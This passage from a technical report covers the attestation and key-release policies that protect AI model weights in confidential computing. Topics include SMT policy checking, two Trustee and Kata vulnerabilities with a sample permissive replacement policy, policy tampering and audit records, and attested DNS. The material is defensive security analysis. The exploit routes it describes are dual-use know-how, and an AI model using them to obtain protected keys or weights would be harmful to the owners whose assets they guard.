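The verification steps in Red Hat's *Configure* for a new Trustee installation confirm only that the service is running and reachable. *Configure* also warns that new reference values can take several minutes to reach Trustee. An owner who withdraws an old image should repeat the negative test after that delay, because an immediate test may still use the old list.

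### Policy builders and scanners

Policy builders such as Intel's prevent many syntax errors in the Rego, like a missing comma or an array used as a set. But the author can still leave out the debug condition. A mistake in the builder can also affect every policy it generates, so its output needs the same negative tests as a policy written by hand.

Scanners check policies already in use for known faults. Prowler's scan of AWS keys, for example, can find a policy that lets someone decrypt without attestation. This is useful in an account with many keys, where an administrator may have forgotten an old policy statement. But a scan for a missing attestation condition doesn't check whether an existing condition contains the right value. It would pass a policy that requires the hash of a vulnerable image, or the all-zero value of a debug enclave. A separate rule could flag the zeros, but the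 scanner would need the owner's list of approved images to check other hashes.

### Proving that no bad request gets through

A test checks a policy against one request at a time. Zelkova, which AWS developed for its access policies, instead translates a policy into logical formulas. A program called an SMT solver then searches for any request that satisfies them. AWS uses this method in its IAM Access Analyzer, which can check whether an edited policy allows anything that the previous version didn't.

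For the key to the weights on AWS, the owner would want the solver to search for a request *r* that satisfies all of these conditions:

```
allowed(r)
action(r) = kms:Decrypt
NOT ( PCR4(r) is "ab12f0" or "cd34e9"  AND  PCR12(r) is zeros )
```

Here PCR4 is the register for the boot program, and PCR12 is the register for its command line. If a request satisfies all three conditions, the solver returns it as a counterexample. If no such request exists, the solver has shown that every permitted decryption comes from an approved image with an unmodified command line. Individual tests could not cover every case, because each register has 2^384 possible values.

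Suppose the account still has AWS's default statement and an IAM policy that permits decryption, and the owner has added one deny statement that tests both registers together. The solver could return a request with PCR4 "ab12f0" and an altered PCR12, which the deny statement doesn't block. If the owner writes a separate deny statement for each register, no counterexample remains, whatever other permissions exist. Without the deny statements, the solver would need every relevant key policy, IAM policy and grant, and could miss a route to the key if one were left out.

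The solver treats "ab12f0" as text and doesn't check whether the image with that hash is safe. It also checks only the question it is given, so if the owner leaves out PCR12, it can report success for a policy that accepts an altered command line. The owner also needs to confirm that the tool they use handles AWS's attestation conditions.

The same approach is harder for Rego because the formulas have to allow for missing claims, claims of the wrong type, and lists of different lengths. They also have to match how the engine treats `not`.

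For a policy that only joins simple conditions with AND, systematic tests can catch many of the same mistakes. The policy for a TDX machine and eight GPUs from the Intel Trust Authority section compares 32 claims with fixed values: seven for the guest, NVIDIA's overall result and three for each GPU. Each claim can have a wrong value, have the wrong type or be missing, so testing one fault at a time takes 96 tests. Testing every combination of good and faulty claims would take 4^32 tests, or about 18 billion billion.

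The 96 tests are enough to cover those combinations because each condition reads one claim and all the conditions must hold, so no other claim can make up for one that fails. One wrong value can represent all the others because each condition uses `==` with a fixed value. The owner also needs separate tests for too few and too many GPUs. If someone later adds an alternative rule, a `not` or a grace period, this reasoning no longer holds and the owner has to test combinations too.

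## Who can change a policy, and how can others tell which one was applied?

Anyone who can edit a release rule can get the key, however carefully the author tested the rule. They can add their own machine's measurement to the approved list, request the key and then restore the old list. If nothing recorded the change, the owner of the weights will later find the correct policy in place.

### CVE-2025-61779: any client could replace the policy

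In Trustee, the attestation policy grades each machine, and the resource policy uses the grades to decide who gets a secret. An administrator who changes either policy is supposed to prove their identity with a private key. Before version 0.15.0, Trustee didn't check this for the attestation policy, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. Any client that could reach the server could replace the policy, for example with this one:

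```rego
package policy
executables := 3
hardware := 2
configuration := 2
```

The rules have no conditions, so every machine gets good grades and the status "affirming". The attacker doesn't need to change the resource policy. The table shows what happens if they start a modified image on genuine AMD hardware.

| The resource policy requires | Original attestation policy | Attacker's attestation policy |
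|---|---|---|
| Affirming status | refuse | **release** |
| Affirming status and the approved init-data hash | refuse | **release** |
| Affirming status and the approved launch measurement | refuse | refuse |

The init-data hash doesn't help because the attacker can supply the approved file and have the modified image ignore it. The last rule uses the measurement from the CPU's detailed claims in the token instead of the grades. This works only if the attestation policy can't overwrite those claims, so the owner should test whether it can.

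OSV gives the flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10. The score reflects serious harm to integrity but none to confidentiality, which understates the danger for a server that holds decryption keys. Upgrading to 0.15.0 stops further unauthorised changes but doesn't show that the stored policy is still the owner's, so the owner should upload the policy again afterwards from their own copy.

### CVE-2026-64676: two calls that skipped the policy

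A policy also has no effect on requests that the software never checks against it. In Kata Containers, the agent inside the guest is supposed to check every instruction from the host against the agent policy. OSV's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) describes two memory-management functions that lacked this check, so the host could call them even if the policy denied every request.

This flaw let the host make the guest move memory to disk or rearrange it, which slows the workload, but the host couldn't read the memory or run code. The feature is off by default. Version 4.0.0 fixes the flaw, so an owner who installed 3.29.0 to fix the file-copying flaw still has this one.

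To find such a fault, the owner would have to start a guest with a policy that refuses everything and try each of the agent's functions from the host, because tests of the policy text can't reveal it.

One of those functions, `SetPolicyRequest`, replaces the policy itself. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), an article by the cloud provider Kvant, warns that if the agent policy permits this function, the host may be able to loosen the policy and then send an instruction that the old policy refused. The init-data hash wouldn't reveal the change, because it describes the file the guest received at launch. The owner should therefore set `SetPolicyRequest` to false.

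### Who can change each rule

| Rule | Who can change it | Available protection |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority policy | anyone with an administrator's API key for the account | optional signature, and a hash in the token |
| Azure Attestation policy | anyone with the Attestation Contributor role, including by inheritance | optional signature, and a hash in the token |
| Key Vault release policy | anyone who may update the key | the owner can make it immutable |
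| Trustee's policies | anyone with the administrator's private key, and the cluster's administrators | authentication of the administrator |
| AWS key policy | anyone with the `kms:PutKeyPolicy` permission | limits on who has that permission |

**Signed policies.** Microsoft lets customers sign the Azure Attestation policies they upload, but it also permits "none" as the signature algorithm. Intel also makes signing optional, and its *Policy signing tool* uses the customer's private key. A signature lets the owner detect an altered policy file, but an administrator can still upload a different policy unless the service accepts only policies signed with a particular key.

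The owner can test this by trying to replace a signed policy with an unsigned one on an instance that protects no real secrets. If the service accepts the replacement, anyone who takes over an administrator's account can change the policy. Even if the service requires a signature, someone could upload an old signed policy that accepts a vulnerable image, unless the service also checks that the uploaded policy is newer than the current one.

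**Immutable policies.** Microsoft's command-line tool has an `--immutable` option for Key Vault release policies. After someone sets it, no customer account, including the owner's, can edit the policy. To approve a new machine, the owner has to create a new key with a new policy. This takes little work if the vault's key encrypts only the symmetric key that decrypts the weights, because the owner can re-encrypt that small key without re-encrypting the weights.

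The attestation policy that supplies the claims can still change, so the immutable release policy should also require a particular `x-ms-policy-hash`. But even a legitimate change to the attestation policy will then prevent every machine from getting the key, so the owner needs a separate backup of the symmetric key.

Immutability also doesn't close the route around the release policy through the `decrypt` and `unwrapKey` permissions.

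According to Confidential Containers, Trustee's Docker installation automatically generates the administrator's key pair and stores the private key in `kbs/config/private.key`. Anyone who can read that file can change the policies. In a sample configuration from Red Hat, the administrator's section also has an `insecure_api` setting, which the owner should leave at false.

On Kubernetes, someone with permission to edit the object that stores a policy can change it without the administrator's key. Red Hat stores the policies in config maps, which are Kubernetes configuration objects, and tells administrators to edit them with `oc edit`. By default, Trustee also keeps its secrets as files on the server, so an administrator who can read those files can get the secrets without changing any policy. Confidential Containers says that the cluster running Trustee must be trusted. The owner of the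 weights should therefore not run Trustee on the hosting company's ordinary cluster.

AWS's default key policy statement allows every KMS operation, including `kms:PutKeyPolicy`. Trail of Bits suggests an administrator role that can manage the key but not decrypt with it. However, that role can edit the policy to let itself decrypt. The separation is still useful because the administrator has to make two calls, one to change the policy and one to decrypt, and the owner can set an alarm for the first.

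None of these controls binds the cloud provider, because the provider runs the software that enforces signature requirements and immutable flags, and could change it. Intel could also change the software behind its own service, although it doesn't also host the machines. With Trustee, whoever operates the server could do the same.

### What the records show

An Intel token lists each policy's ID, version and hash. A key server has to check the hash as well as the ID, because Intel lets anyone with an administrator's API key update an existing policy.

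Intel's sample token can't be used to work out how the policy hash is calculated. It lists the same hash for four policies, but two matched and two didn't, and identical policies would give the same result on the same evidence. The hash is 48 bytes long, which is consistent with SHA-384. A policy's owner can test this by hashing their own policy file and comparing the result with the hash in a test token. If the two differ, the service may be hashing an encoded or signed form of the policy.

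Azure's tokens contain one policy hash, `x-ms-policy-hash`, which identifies the attestation policy but not Key Vault's release policy. In a sample from Microsoft, the hash is 32 bytes long, the same length as a SHA-256 hash.

According to AWS, its CloudTrail log includes the measurements from each attested enclave's request to KMS. An auditor can compare these with a list of approved images without seeing the key policy. A successful `Decrypt` event without any measurements suggests that someone used the key without attestation, for example through a leftover permission.

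| Record | What a third party can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intel token | which policies ran, whether they matched, and whether their text has changed | whether the key server obeyed the result |
| Azure token | which attestation policy ran | which release policy Key Vault applied |
| CloudTrail event | which enclave image made the request | which key policy was in force at that moment |

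### Why a hash needs the text

Suppose another company has fine-tuned the model and wants to confirm that the key goes only to approved machines. The owner gives it an Intel token showing that the owner's policy matched and has the hash "7be1". If last month's token had the same hash, the company knows that the policy hasn't changed. But nobody can work out the policy's text from its hash, so the company still doesn't know what the policy allows, such as whether it accepts machines in debug mode.

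The owner therefore has to hand over the policy as well. Only the account's administrators can read it within Intel's service. The company can then hash the text, compare the result with the hash in the token and read the rules. It needs exactly the same file, since one extra space gives a different hash.

The rules contain more hashes. If the policy requires the measurement "91eb2b", the company has to find out which image produces it, ideally by building the image from source code and getting the same measurement. Otherwise, it knows only that the policy approves one particular image, which could copy out the weights.

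The company also can't tell whether a collection of tokens is complete. If the owner presents forty that follow the rule, there may have been a forty-first release that didn't. CloudTrail is better in this respect because AWS writes the log, but an outside auditor normally has to get it from the account's owner.

### Running the verifier inside a TEE

One way to depend less on the verifier's operator is to run the verifier in a TEE and have it attest too. Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024) describes how Intel does this:

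1. Every service that helps to produce a token runs in a TEE.
2. When a service starts, Intel saves its quote, its ID and the current policy requirements in a database backed by a ledger.
3. Each token lists the IDs of the services that handled the request, in a claim called `verifier_instance_ids`.
4. The customer runs a tool that uses these IDs to check the services' saved evidence.

This makes it harder to slip a modified verifier into the service. But Intel says the check compares each enclave with "Intel's expected policy". A customer who hasn't examined the code behind those measurements learns that the service is the one Intel approved, but not whether it evaluates policies correctly. The check also doesn't stop an administrator in the customer's own account from changing a policy.

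Owners can protect their own verifiers in the same way. Intel's Appraisal Engine runs on the customer's computer, where a malicious user could modify the signing key, so Intel suggests using a confidential virtual machine if the platform isn't otherwise protected. Kvant runs Trustee on IBM's Secure Execution technology so that its cluster administrators can't access it. The Confidential Containers project says that Trustee can run in another enclave, and that official support for running it inside Confidential Containers is in development.

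Someone still has to check the verifier's evidence. Kvant's article explains where Trustee runs but not how a customer would attest it. The customer needs their own rule for this, such as the one measurement they accept for Trustee, and has to keep that rule on a computer they trust.

The evidence also has to cover the policy. If an administrator can upload a new policy after Trustee starts, the launch measurement stays the same whichever policy is in force. The owner could include the policy in the measured configuration, but would then have to restart the server with a new measurement for every policy change. If the policy is stored on disk instead, the host might restart the server with an old copy, and the TEE might not detect this.

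### Attested DNS: a public log of policies

Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, propose a design that keeps policies and evidence in a public log. They object to verifiers that only issue tokens, because the recipient has to trust another party and has less to audit. Their criticism covers Azure's verifier, although five of the six authors worked at Microsoft's Azure Research.

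The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory of names and addresses. Attested DNS, or aDNS, adds a policy to a domain and lists only machines that satisfy it. Suppose the owner of the weights uses the name `model.conf`:

1. **Policy.** The owner writes a registration policy, which is a JavaScript function that returns true or false. Anyone can look it up under `_policy.model.conf`.
2. **Evidence.** A machine starts in a TEE, creates new keys and obtains an attestation report. The report covers its software, its configuration, its domain name, its public keys and the time.
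3. **Registration.** The machine sends the report to the aDNS server, which checks the hardware's signature, the name, the age of the report and the policy.
4. **Publication.** If everything is in order, aDNS publishes the machine's address, public key and report as DNS records, and writes the change to an append-only ledger.
5. **Connection.** A client looks up these records, checks the report and confirms that the machine it has reached holds the listed key.

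A registered machine can also use its listed key to identify itself to other services. The owner's key server could therefore send the decryption key for the weights to any machine registered under `model.conf`, and the registration policy would serve as the release policy.

The aDNS server runs as a group of SGX enclaves that keep the same ledger, which makes it harder for an attacker to bring back an old configuration. Named members must vote to change a registration policy. The ledger records the voting rules at its start, then each vote and decision. If aDNS had a flaw like the one in Trustee, an attacker might still change a policy, but replacing it and then restoring it should leave two entries in the ledger.

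#### Measured overhead

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote a Firefox extension that checks the reports and measured how long it took to open a connection to a test service:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Open a connection without aDNS | 41 ms |
| Open a connection with aDNS | 41 ms |
| The same two, using a public encrypted DNS service | 83 ms each |
| Check a report, AMD SEV-SNP / Intel SGX | 13 ms / 27 ms |
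| Register a machine, AMD SEV-SNP / Intel SGX | 218 ms / 263 ms |
| Register an SGX machine when aDNS must first fetch supporting data | 2.1 s |
| Get a web certificate from Let's Encrypt | about 7.5 s |

The connection takes no longer with aDNS because the browser looks up and checks the extra records while it sets up the encrypted connection. In the first test, the lookup took 4 ms and checking an SGX report took 27 ms, while setting up the connection took 40 ms. With a very close server, setup would take less time, and part of the check would delay the connection.

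The server answered up to 1,350 queries a second, which the authors consider sufficient because ordinary DNS caches can handle repeated lookups. aDNS can also issue attestation tokens for key servers that expect them. Issuing a token took under 78 ms locally and 160 ms remotely.

The test service ran an AI inference program on four AMD processor cores, without a GPU. The measurements therefore don't include the time to check the eight GPUs that the owner of the weights might use.

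#### What aDNS leaves to trust

Every client has to trust the TEE hardware and the manufacturers' certificates. Beyond that, it depends on how much the client checks for itself:

| Client | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Checks the report against its own policy | its own policy; aDNS only delivers the records |
| Checks the report against the published policy | the owner's choice of policy, and the aDNS server that accepted it |
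| Checks only that the machine's key is in DNS | the aDNS servers to have checked the report, and the signatures on DNS records |
| Ordinary browser | also its DNS resolver and the companies that issue web certificates |

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about the first row. According to its text, this client's security doesn't depend on the service's owner or operator, but its summary table lists the parent domain's aDNS server as trusted.

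For ordinary browsers, aDNS publishes a record stating that certificate authorities should issue certificates only through aDNS. An authority that ignored the record could certify a machine outside any TEE. Public certificate logs would expose this, but only afterwards.

The design also requires trust in about 200,000 lines of code inside the server's enclaves and in the group that governs the topmost aDNS server. That group decides which aDNS software lower domains may run. Those domains can tighten the rules for aDNS servers but not loosen them.

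A published policy can still be flawed. The paper's sample policy compares two hashes but doesn't check for debug mode, so it would accept an approved image in debug mode unless the verification code itself rejects such machines. Someone has to read the policies to find such flaws, and the operator has to publish the ledger before an auditor can examine the full history.

The log can't take back a key once it has been released, either. If the members approve an attacker's image and the owner notices an hour later, the attacker may already have the weights. An owner who uses aDNS for key release could have the key server refuse machines registered under a policy that has been public for less than a day. That would give others time to object, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.
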